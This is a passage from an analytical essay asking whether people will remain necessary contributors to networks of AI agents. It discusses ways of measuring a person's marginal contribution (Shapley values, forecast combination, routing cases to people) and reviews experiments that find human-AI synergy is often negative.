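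The remaining question about premise 4 is whether single models have already become general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that they never will, because human-level intelligence would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It also argues that rising benchmark scores are no evidence to the contrary. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of generality, but AI systems in 2026 have done much more than pass benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues list OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and draft repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Even if general intelligence is impossible for machines, that doesn't settle which of the tasks people still do will stay out of their reach.

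Genewein and colleagues themselves describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". They name weaknesses in learning continually from experience, handling very long inputs and planning robustly. If this is right, no single model is yet a counterexample to the fourth premise, but the premise has lost much of its appeal. A patchwork covers one agent's weakness with another's strength, so it helps little with weaknesses that all the agents share, although shared notes and databases may make up for some of them.

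It is also unclear what counts as a network. The large teams of agents that now work on mathematics may be many copies of one system. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, with the same general model given different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. If one copy could do the same work alone given enough time, the single system is already general and the team is only faster. If only the team can do it, a network did become general first, but without the diversity that premise 4 describes. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical models can become more capable than its members. The answer matters a great deal for AI safety but little for whether humans are part of the first general intelligence, since either way it could consist entirely of machines.

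### Collectives made only of AI

Genewein and colleagues describe what such a collective might look like. It could be a fully automated company, a market in which agents buy one another's services, or a single organisation of near-identical agents under central direction. Much of what makes these arrangements attractive comes from the fact that an AI system is software:

- **Copying.** A company that needs another experienced engineer has to find or train one. A collective of AI agents can copy the engineer it has, including everything that agent remembers, and stop the copy when the job is done.
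- **Communication.** People form hierarchies partly because nobody can talk to thousands of colleagues. An AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee.
- **Shared experience.** Agents built on the same model can share what they learn directly, by exchanging the adjustments that training makes to it, while people have to explain things to each other.

Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model may be less likely to work against each other. These advantages grow with computing power. A person who has to approve each step slows such a collective down, because its other members work faster.

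AI-only collectives would have problems too. They would still have to wait for physical experiments to finish. A persuasive error could spread from agent to agent, and near-identical agents may be bad at noticing it because they tend to make the same mistakes. People make different mistakes, so catching such errors is perhaps their best opportunity to contribute. But AI models built by other companies from different data could also make different mistakes. The need for diversity is therefore a reason to include several kinds of mind, and people are one option.

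Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other because they can take in and pass on very little information compared with how much their brains process. A machine that can send and receive huge quantities of data may never need such models and so may not develop them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of these abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough. If it isn't, people would have something to contribute that more computing power does not easily replace.

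### Members, nodes or hired specialists

The proponents agree that people will be in the network, but mean quite different things by it.

| Source | What people are | What could make them unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Members of institutions that also include far more AI agents | Institutions that give every role to AI |
| Weyl, in the Harvard Gazette | Participants whose feedback keeps AI safe and useful | Another source of good feedback |
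| Malone | The source of general intelligence and of skills that machines lack | Machines that have both |
| Schneider | Nodes that exchange information with the system | Nothing, since a node need not be useful |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Hired specialists, or else coordinators and checkers | AI that can do those jobs |

Malone is the most explicit about the role of people. He thinks real general AI will probably be a "society of mind", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for many simple agents that are intelligent only together. Until it arrives, he argues, people and machines should work on problems as one group, in which "humans can supply the general intelligence". He objects to the phrase "humans in the loop". People already do most things in groups, so he thinks we should talk about putting computers in the group. His argument gives people a role only until machines have general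 intelligence too, so it cannot show that people will be needed afterwards.

Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. With one trillion agents, people would be less than 1% of the total. A small minority can still be indispensable, as pilots are on an airliner, but their own account of institutions weakens their case. They say a court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they want institutions for AI agents to work the same way. Such an institution can keep running after machines have taken every role. Their reason for keeping people is political. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. That is a good reason to give people power in the network, but it doesn't show that people will improve the network's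 answers.

Schneider's argument requires the least contribution from people. She counts anything that supplies sensory information or computes a function for the system as a node, so a beach camera that cannot receive signals is a node, though not a d-node. Her main example of people as d-nodes is social media, where users provide data and algorithms respond with content that keeps them scrolling. These users are in a feedback loop, but often as the system's targets. She also warns of "dissolvence", in which parts can lose freedom as a whole forms around them, as cells do in an animal. The Global Brain Argument could therefore be sound even if the people in the global brain contribute little and have even less say in its decisions. Schneider does not claim otherwise, and is mostly worried about how such a system would treat people.

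Besides the network that hires people for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature economy of agents in which "the primary human role is orchestration and verification". Both networks contain people and AI agents, but in the economy the people run the agents instead of working for them. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks of people and machines, explains that what such a group can do depends on who connects to whom, what each member contributes and how information moves. A list of members is therefore a poor guide to the group's abilities. Adding machines can also reduce what the people contribute, as when players lose interest in a game after bots join it.

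The difference also bears on the worry that including people makes the claim trivial. What people do and decide has to count as well as their presence, because otherwise a hospital and its vending machine would form a general intelligence. A surveyor whom an AI agent pays to photograph a bridge does little and decides almost nothing. A city council that chooses which bridge to build and leaves the design to AI also does a small part of the work, but it sets the goal for the rest.

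Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty in defining superintelligence as something that outperforms people. People use tools, so in theory they could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. The report therefore compares the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It also considers a stricter definition based on "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people leaves its performance virtually unchanged. Genewein and colleagues decide against this definition, partly because people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. That objection concerns who sets the aims, so the definition could still be correct about who supplies the answers.

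Premise 5 requires the obsolescence comparison, which compares how well a group does with its people and without them. Li and colleagues use a different test for collective intelligence, which is whether a group does better than its best member. A team of AI agents that solves a problem none of them could solve alone passes their test, but may do no better if people join. A plumber who consults a useless chatbot fails their test, because the pair does no better than the plumber would alone. But the plumber is clearly contributing, since the pair does much better than the chatbot would alone.

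Someone can therefore accept premises 1 to 4 and still expect people to drop out of the work. People could also remain necessary even if most of the argument is wrong. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, for example, denies that machines can reach general intelligence at all, which would leave people to do whatever machines cannot. The dispute depends on premise 5, which the history of human co-operation cannot settle. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) still treats whether mixed groups can do better than people or AI alone as a central question. Answering it for a particular kind of work requires comparing the results with and without the people.

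## How to measure what a person adds

There is more than one way to compare a group's results with and without a person. The person's seat can stay empty, a machine can take it, or the person can stay and ask for something different. This gives three tests:

1. Removal: how much worse do the results get if the person leaves and nobody takes over?
2. Replacement: how much worse do they get if the best available machine takes over?
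3. Steering: if the person had wanted something else, would the outcome have changed to match?

The tests can disagree. Imagine a hospital that uses AI to read scans and plan treatment. A radiologist looks at every scan after the AI has read it. The AI alone finds 90 of every 100 tumours, the AI and radiologist together find 94, and the AI paired with another company's AI would find 95. A nurse notices and records that a patient has stopped eating, which no sensor would have detected. A patient tells the planning system that she would rather be at home than live a few months longer in hospital. A manager signs every plan without reading it.

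| | Removal | Replacement | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 4 more tumours missed | Nothing lost | No |
| Nurse | Worse plans | Worse plans | No |
| Patient | Survival figures improve | Survival figures improve | Yes |
| Manager | Nothing lost | Nothing lost | No |

The radiologist is a contributor today but will stop being one when the hospital buys the other AI. If survival is the measure, the patient makes the results worse, which is a good reason not to use survival as the only measure. The removal and replacement tests both need a standard of success fixed beforehand, but the patient's role in the collective is to change that standard. A contributor can therefore be either someone whose removal would make the results worse or someone whose removal would change what the collective aims at, and the manager is neither.

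Many studies use an easier test than any of these, which is whether people do better with AI than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can pass this test by always following its advice. The paper then asks why anyone should involve a person at all, leaving aside legal and ethical reasons. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter test, defining a mixed team as complementary only if neither a team of people nor a team of AI systems could do better.

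Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, ran something close to a replacement test. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, then statistically combined the answers in pairs. A person and a program often did better than two people or two programs because their mistakes were less alike. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 for mixed pairs and about 0.7 for pairs of the same kind. But the advantage appeared only when the person and the program were about equally accurate, and the programs dated from the 2010s.

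A test of whether a person steers the outcome needs someone to try different aims and see whether the outcome changes. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend that people set goals and constraints and approve important decisions, but having these roles doesn't show that the outcome follows their wishes. A committee that chooses among three AI-drafted budgets has little influence if all three close the same library. The outcome must also change in the direction the person wanted, so a clerk who changes it by typing a wrong dose isn't steering it.

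The result of a removal test also depends on how long the person is away. The AI note writer on Community Notes, for example, could keep working for a while if the human writers left, but a week-long test would not capture the loss of whatever it would have learned from their future notes.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose that a person alone scores 60 on some task, an AI system alone scores 90, and the two together score 92. At least four numbers could describe who contributed what:

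| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the person do alone? | 60 − 0 | 60 |
| How much does the AI help the person? | 92 − 60 | 32 |
| How much would the pair lose if the person left? | 92 − 90 | 2 |
| What is the person's fair share of the 92? | (60 + 2) / 2 | 31 |

In the removal test, taking the person away lowers the score from 92 to 90, so the person's marginal contribution is 2. This equals the pair's synergy only because the AI is the better of the two. If the person scored 90 alone and the AI 60, the synergy would still be 2, but removing the person would lower the score by 32. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, going from 90 to 92 removes a fifth of the errors.

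The 31 is the person's Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. It averages what a member adds over every order in which the group could have formed. If the person comes first, the score goes from 0 to 60. If the AI is already there, the person raises it from 90 to 92. The average of 60 and 2 is 31, and the same calculation gives the AI 61, so the two shares add up to 92. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement (2019)* lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

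- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members who would add the same amount to any team get the same share.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the group does two tasks, each member's share of the combined result is the sum of their shares of each.

These are sensible conditions for dividing a bonus, but they make the Shapley value a poor guide to whether the group still needs someone. Suppose the AI improves until it scores 99 alone, and the pair also scores 99. The person's marginal contribution is now zero, but their Shapley value is still 30, because half of the calculation is based on the person joining before the AI. Both figures are correct, so someone arguing for keeping people or for cutting the payroll can quote whichever helps their case. But only the marginal contribution measures how much the group's score would fall if the person left.

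Marginal contributions have a different flaw. They don't add up to the total, and in the original example they come to only 34 out of 92. They can also add up to more than the total. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If only one flag is available and it is positive, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%. If both flags are positive, it is 83.1%. Suppose doctors treat only when the chance is above 50%. Then neither flag is useful alone, and removing either the doctor or the AI would lose the whole benefit. Each therefore has a marginal contribution of 100% of the benefit, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

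In a larger group, a person's credit depends on who else is in it. *Crowd IQ (2024)* applies the Shapley value to groups of people who take an intelligence test together, and calls the result "contextual IQ". Answering more questions correctly generally raises a member's contextual IQ, but correct answers count for less if everyone else has them too. Adding capable AI systems to the group can therefore reduce a person's credit even if the person does just as well as before.

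### What variety is worth

The usual argument for including people is that they think differently from machines. Some well-known mathematics appears to support this. The diversity prediction theorem, popularised by the social scientist Scott Page, is about groups that average their guesses:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Written out, with sᵢ for each of n guesses, c for their average and θ for the truth, it is

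(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it is always true. If a jar holds 100 marbles, an AI guesses 110 and a person guesses 60, their average guess is 85, with a squared error of 225. Their individual squared errors, 100 and 1,600, average 850. Each guess is 25 away from the group's average, so the diversity is 625, and the group's squared error is 850 − 625 = 225.

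The group did much better than its average member but worse than the AI, whose squared error was only 100. The theorem guarantees that a group never does worse than its average member, but it doesn't compare the group with its best member. More diversity isn't always better, either. If the person guesses 40 instead, diversity rises from 625 to 1,225, but the average individual error rises by more, so the collective error goes up to 625. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles here. The group's guess is perfect if every member's guess is, but no amount of disagreement is enough on its own to make it perfect.

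In 2004 Lu Hong and Page made a bolder claim, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". They supported it with a simulation and a theorem. The mathematician Abigail Thompson describes both in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and rejects the conclusion.

In the simulation, simple programs search for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each program is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. The program (4, 12, 13), for example, checks the value 4 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries 12 places, then 13, and repeats the list until no step leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 such programs. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* explains that the programs in a group work in relay, with each starting from the best point the previous one found. A group of ten programs picked at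 random did better than a group of the ten that did best alone.

Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result, partly because three of the ten best programs in that run use the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. They all get stuck at the same points, so a relay gains nothing from having more than one of them. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives the more general explanation that experts at a task tend to be alike, so a random group searches more widely, at least when the problem has many false peaks and there are many possible methods.

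Thompson objects that Hong and Page wrongly credit the benefit to diversity. Groups that Thompson selected to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random group. Randomness is well known to improve algorithms, and it may explain the benefit here.

The theorem holds up less well. It assumes that no program always finds the top, that at every other point some program can make progress, and that one program is the best. It also needs an unlimited supply of copies of each program. In Thompson's illustration, each roll of a die selects one of six programs. Fifty rolls almost certainly select all six kinds, which together always reach the top. The best 50 programs from 10,000 rolls are almost certainly all copies of the same program, which sometimes gets stuck. So the random group does better, but only because the rules fill the group of "experts" with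 copies of one program.

Thompson is right about the theorem, which has very little bearing on hiring people or adding them to a group of AI systems. Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that an earlier study confirmed the prediction when participants estimated how many marbles were in a jar, but not when the same people worked on a statistical problem.

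Romaniega concludes that the theorem depends on having a problem-solver who can make progress where the others fall short. A person doesn't have to be very different from the others overall to do this, and being very different doesn't guarantee it. The model also assumes that no member ever makes a solution worse. People who can overrule an AI system sometimes do, so they add value only if their corrections outweigh the damage.

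### When a person improves an estimate

For numerical estimates, it is possible to work out exactly when a weaker partner helps. Suppose a person and an AI system both forecast next month's sales, and neither tends to be too high or too low overall. Let σH and σA be the spreads (standard deviations) of their errors, with the AI's the smaller. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. A mix that gives weight w to the person and 1 − w to the AI has an average squared error of

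w²σH² + (1 − w)²σA² + 2w(1 − w)ρσHσA

With w = 0, this is just the AI's own squared error, σA². Giving the person a very small weight changes it by roughly 2w(ρσHσA − σA²), since the terms in w² are too small to matter. The change is an improvement only if the bracket is negative, which means

ρ < σA/σH

The best weight on the person is

w = (σA² − ρσHσA) / (σH² + σA² − 2ρσHσA)

Bates and Granger proposed this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Physicists use the same formula to pool measurements from different experiments, as Lista explains in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016).

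In this example, σH = 10 and ρ = 0.3, and the AI improves while the person stays the same. In the last column, a second AI replaces the person. It is as accurate as the first, and its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the first AI's, similar to what Steyvers and colleagues found for pairs of programs.

| AI's error (σA) | Best weight on the person | Error of the best mix | Error with equal weights | Error of two AIs |
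|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10.5% | 4.9 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0% | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, adding the person helps more than adding another AI. When the AI's error falls to 5, the person can still reduce it, but only to 4.9, and only if given the right weight. Weighting the two equally produces an error of 6.2, which is worse than using the AI alone. When the AI's error falls to 3, the person adds nothing.

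As σA falls, the person fails the replacement test much earlier than the removal test. With these numbers, a second AI becomes the better partner once σA falls to about 7, even though the two AIs make similar mistakes. The person's mistakes are more independent but also bigger, and below that point their size matters more than their independence.

The person's help runs out at ρ = σA/σH because their estimate then behaves like the AI's estimate with extra noise added, so it contains nothing new. If the correlation is even higher, the best weight is negative, which Lista notes can happen whenever two measurements are strongly correlated. The person then tends to make the AI's mistakes in exaggerated form. Their estimate still carries information, because one can improve the AI's estimate by moving it slightly away from theirs.

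If the errors are independent, the person always helps, but the benefit can be tiny. With σA = 1 and ρ = 0, the best weight on the person is about 1%, and the error falls from 1.000 to 0.995.

The correlation stays low when the person has information that the AI lacks. In Amin and colleagues' model, people and AI systems each see some of the available clues and average them. Suppose there are 100 clues, of which the AI could in principle see 80. The person has 30, including 10 that the AI can't see, such as how a patient looked on walking in. An early AI that sees 20 clues at random will share about five of them with the person. A later one that sees all 80 will share 20. In both cases the AI shares 25% of its clues with the person, which is why Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a stable feature of a field. But the share of the person's clues that the AI also has rises from a sixth to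 two thirds. After that, only the 10 clues that the AI can't see matter. In this model, the condition ρ < σA/σH holds exactly when the person has at least one clue that the AI lacks.

So people's value in making estimates may last longest where important facts are hard to record. That value would shrink if cameras or sensors gave AI systems access to those facts. Some clues are more valuable than others, and the model leaves out skill in interpreting them.

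Even when a person has something to add, someone has to combine their estimate with the AI's properly. Amin and colleagues study people who treat an AI's advice as independent confirmation when it partly rests on evidence they have already used, and so count that evidence twice. If the overlap is large, they can do worse with the AI's advice than without it. In their model, if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone always ends up doing best.

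Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a related problem: when can a person who doesn't know how accurate an AI is use its forecasts with a guarantee of doing no worse than they would alone? If the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, it is enough to know that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, to make up for it. This tests what the AI adds to the person, but the correlations they measured also matter for what the person adds to the AI.

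On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5-family models had a correlation of 0.96. The average squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model. Taking square roots gives a threshold σA/σH of about 0.94. The correlation is above that threshold, so the human forecasts would get no positive weight in a simple mix. This estimate is rough, because the people's raw forecasts were badly calibrated and the best correction brought their error down to 0.154. On 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22 and people were more accurate than the model. Combining the two gave an error less than 3% lower than that of the corrected human forecasts alone.

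Byun and Wilder also told the models to reason differently from people, for example by taking a contrarian view. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks. They think developers would have to train models specifically to complement people.

In the example with σA = 5, the person's share of the credit depends on how it is measured. Their weight in the mix is 10.5%. Lista describes two other measures that physicists use. One compares the information in a single measurement with the information in the whole combination, and would give the person 24%. The other, the only removal test of the three, measures how much information the combination would lose without that measurement, and would give the person 4%.

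### Sending the person only some cases

A weak forecaster may still be excellent at certain cases. Instead of mixing two answers every time, a group can let the AI handle most cases and send the rest to a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety (2026)* sets out the arithmetic:

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the AI + cases the person rescues − cases the person spoils

The person rescues a case if they get it right and the AI would have got it wrong, and spoils a case if they get it wrong and the AI would have got it right. Cases that never reach the person count as neither.

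Suppose there are 1,000 cases. The AI would get 900 right, and the person would get 600 right, including 60 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. The result depends on which cases the person sees:

| Cases sent to the person | Rescued | Spoiled | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 100 at random | about 6 | about 36 | 870 |
| The 100 on which the AI is least sure | 30 | 10 | 920 |
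| Exactly the 60 that only the person gets right | 60 | 0 | 960 |

In the third row, the AI would have got half of the 100 cases wrong. The person gets 30 of those right, and 40 of the other 50. The pair reaches 92%, the same result as in the credit example, although the person alone reaches only 60%. Sending cases at random gives a worse result than using the AI alone.

This arrangement requires cases in which the person does better than the AI and a way to recognise them. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove a version of this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. In their example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. The figures show the average error in grades.

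| | Doctor | Algorithm | Weight on the doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The doctor and the algorithm do better together than either does alone, because each has more influence on the patients they are good at. If the doctor's errors were 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's 0.35 and 0.65, with the same averages and weights, the pair's error would be 0.53, worse than the algorithm alone. The doctor would still be better with type 2 patients, but not by enough to offset the errors added by the doctor's influence on type 1. With these same errors, if the doctor had 90% of the influence on type 1 patients and 10% on type 2, the pair's error would be 0.79, worse than either alone.

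Donahue and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let w be the doctor's weight for a type of patient. For each type, take the amount by which the algorithm's error is above its own average, and subtract the amount by which the doctor's error is above the doctor's average. Call the result d. The pair beats both members only if

(doctor's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the doctor < covariance of w and d

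In the successful example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is how much the pair improves on the algorithm. The left side is the loss from involving someone who is worse on average, and it grows as the AI improves. The right side is the gain from involving them at the right times.

They also show that the pair cannot beat both members if one of them is at least as good on every type of case, or if the weights never vary. Donahue and colleagues assume that the pair's error on each type of case lies between the two members' errors, which is reasonable when one side or the other ends up deciding. But an average of two numbers can have a smaller error than either member's, because a guess that is too high can cancel one that is too low. This is why a fixed weight of 10.5% could help in the previous section.

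A pair may do better overall but worse for some people. In the successful example, type 2 patients were better off with the doctor alone, with an error of 0.35 compared with 0.46 for the pair. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a pair that beats both of its members overall will do no better than the unaided person on at least one type of case.

Recognising the right cases is the difficult part. One possible signal is confidence. A fact-checking service, for example, could pass on the claims its AI is least sure about. This works only if the AI is more often right when it is more confident. Steyvers and colleagues found that using people's ratings of their own confidence made the combined human-AI answers more accurate, and that using the programs' confidence scores helped even more.

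*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a harder task. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models had to tell real summaries of neuroscience studies from versions with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Yet when the researchers combined the answers and gave more weight to confident ones, adding a person improved every team of models, and a person was a better partner for a model than another model was. When they ignored confidence, teams with people no longer reliably did better. The researchers avoided the best models available because a far superior teammate might have left the person nothing to add.

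Disagreement is another signal. *The hybrid confirmation tree (2026)* describes a procedure in which a person and an AI first decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In simulations, this can beat both the AI and a majority vote of people, even when the AI is less accurate than people, provided that people tend to make the same mistakes as each other and different ones from the AI. If people's mistakes resemble the AI's more than each other's, which is unlikely, the procedure never beats both.

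Better AI makes the sorting harder, because there are fewer mistakes left to find. Suppose the AI now gets 990 of the 1,000 cases right, and a warning system sends 50 cases to the person, including all 10 of the AI's mistakes. The person is as accurate as before, so they correct 6 of the 10 mistakes, but they also make mistakes on 8 of the 40 cases that the AI had right. The total falls to 988, so the AI would have done better alone, even though the warning system flagged every mistake.

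## What experiments on people working with AI have found

Experiments can show whether people improve on the AI systems they work with, but only if researchers also test the AI alone. Many don't, because they are looking for augmentation, which means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the person with AI must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If H is the person's score, A is the AI's and T is their score together, augmentation is T > H and synergy is T > max(H, A).

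Suppose people score 60 on a test without AI and 80 with it, which is augmentation. If the AI alone would have scored 70, there is also synergy, because the person added 10 points to what the AI could do. If the AI alone would have scored 90, the person lowered the score by 10 points. Comparing only people with AI and people without it doesn't distinguish these cases, because the person's marginal contribution is T − A (the team's score minus the AI's score alone), and A is never measured.

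### Better than the person, worse than the AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and supplied 370 effect sizes comparing the three. Malone also wrote *Superminds*.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary). A correction keeps small studies from exaggerating the difference. If people average 60 points alone and 65 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 69% of people without it. By convention, 0.2 is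 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative g means the combination did worse.

On average, g was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better side would have done alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate how much depends on the people:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
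| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. Without the person, accuracy would have been 4 percentage points higher on the hotel task and 17 points lower on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The same pattern held across the whole collection. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people were the stronger side and −0.54 when the AI was. The second figure matters more here because it comes from comparing the combination with the AI alone, which is a removal test for the person. In these experiments, the results would usually have been better without the person. The method slightly understates synergy, because whichever side scored higher may have done so partly by luck. But that would lower both figures, so it doesn't explain why they have opposite signs.

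Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 for decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creative tasks such as writing. The creative result came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but it gave some reason to hope that people would work better with generative AI.

### The same result with newer AI

Two years later, the same team followed up with *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered only experiments with generative AI and had AI agents do almost all of the reviewing. The agents started from 1,759 papers and followed citations until they had 15,495. GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then read the full papers, accepted 420 and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. The system will repeat the search as new studies appear, and the figures here are from 26 October 2026.

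| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

Two almost entirely separate sets of studies, on different kinds of AI, found the same thing. Their 95% confidence intervals (in brackets) overlap, so these figures don't show that synergy has become worse.

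Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer review tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but they can't show that the person improved on what the AI would have done alone. A large gain from AI can be a sign that the person matters less, because people gained most when the AI was better than they were. The earlier review found that adding a person usually made the results worse under that same condition.

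Averages like these are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because some combinations of people and AI did much better or much worse than average. An estimated 93.8% of the variation in the synergy results (a statistic called I²) reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Leaving out eight unusual experiments changed the average from −0.35 to −0.20, a smaller loss but still unlikely to be due to chance.

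Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results for both augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they compared many features of the studies and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Tasks may also be easier to divide when people and AI are good at different things, in which case the better results would come from the type of task rather than from dividing it.

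In an automated review, an agent may miss a study or misread its design without readers noticing, and an early error affects everything that follows. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, as what they call a sanity check. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, check samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These are good results for a small check, though models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

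I am more worried about the studies than about the agents that read them.

The review included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review is slow, the AI systems in the experiments were almost certainly weaker than those available at the time of the review. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the augmentation estimate of 0.53 may be a little high. The synergy results showed no clear sign of this pattern.

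AI doesn't always improve people's work either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence.

### Larger groups and working teams

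Most of these experiments pair one person with one AI system, but the claim about collective intelligence is about groups. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested groups of up to five physicians and five language models. They took 2,133 written cases, and 40,762 diagnoses physicians had already made of them, from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three other models for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

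The physicians and models did not communicate with each other. A program converted their answers into standard medical terms, so that synonyms counted as the same diagnosis, and then added up points for each diagnosis. A diagnosis earned 1 point for being first on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of the physician or model that gave the list. Suppose three lists have equal weights and each puts a different wrong diagnosis first, but all three put the right one, a blood clot in the lung, second. The clot gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1, so the group ranks the right diagnosis first even though none of its members did.

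Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models combined did better than 85% of physicians. Adding one physician still improved every model, and adding physicians improved the five-model group. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians had included it 55% to 65% of the time. A weaker partner is useful when it makes different mistakes, and the models' mistakes were more like each other's than like the physicians'.

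This is strong evidence that people can improve the answers of AI systems that outperform them. The physicians passed the removal test, and they still improved the answers when all five models were combined. But the best model gained least from them, and all five models are now old. The platform also picked cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues think the improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. Because nobody interacted, the study is closer to the wisdom of crowds than to collective intelligence in Cui and Yasseri's sense.

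For *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2026), Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 people in October 2024, each with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace with a chat window. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement.

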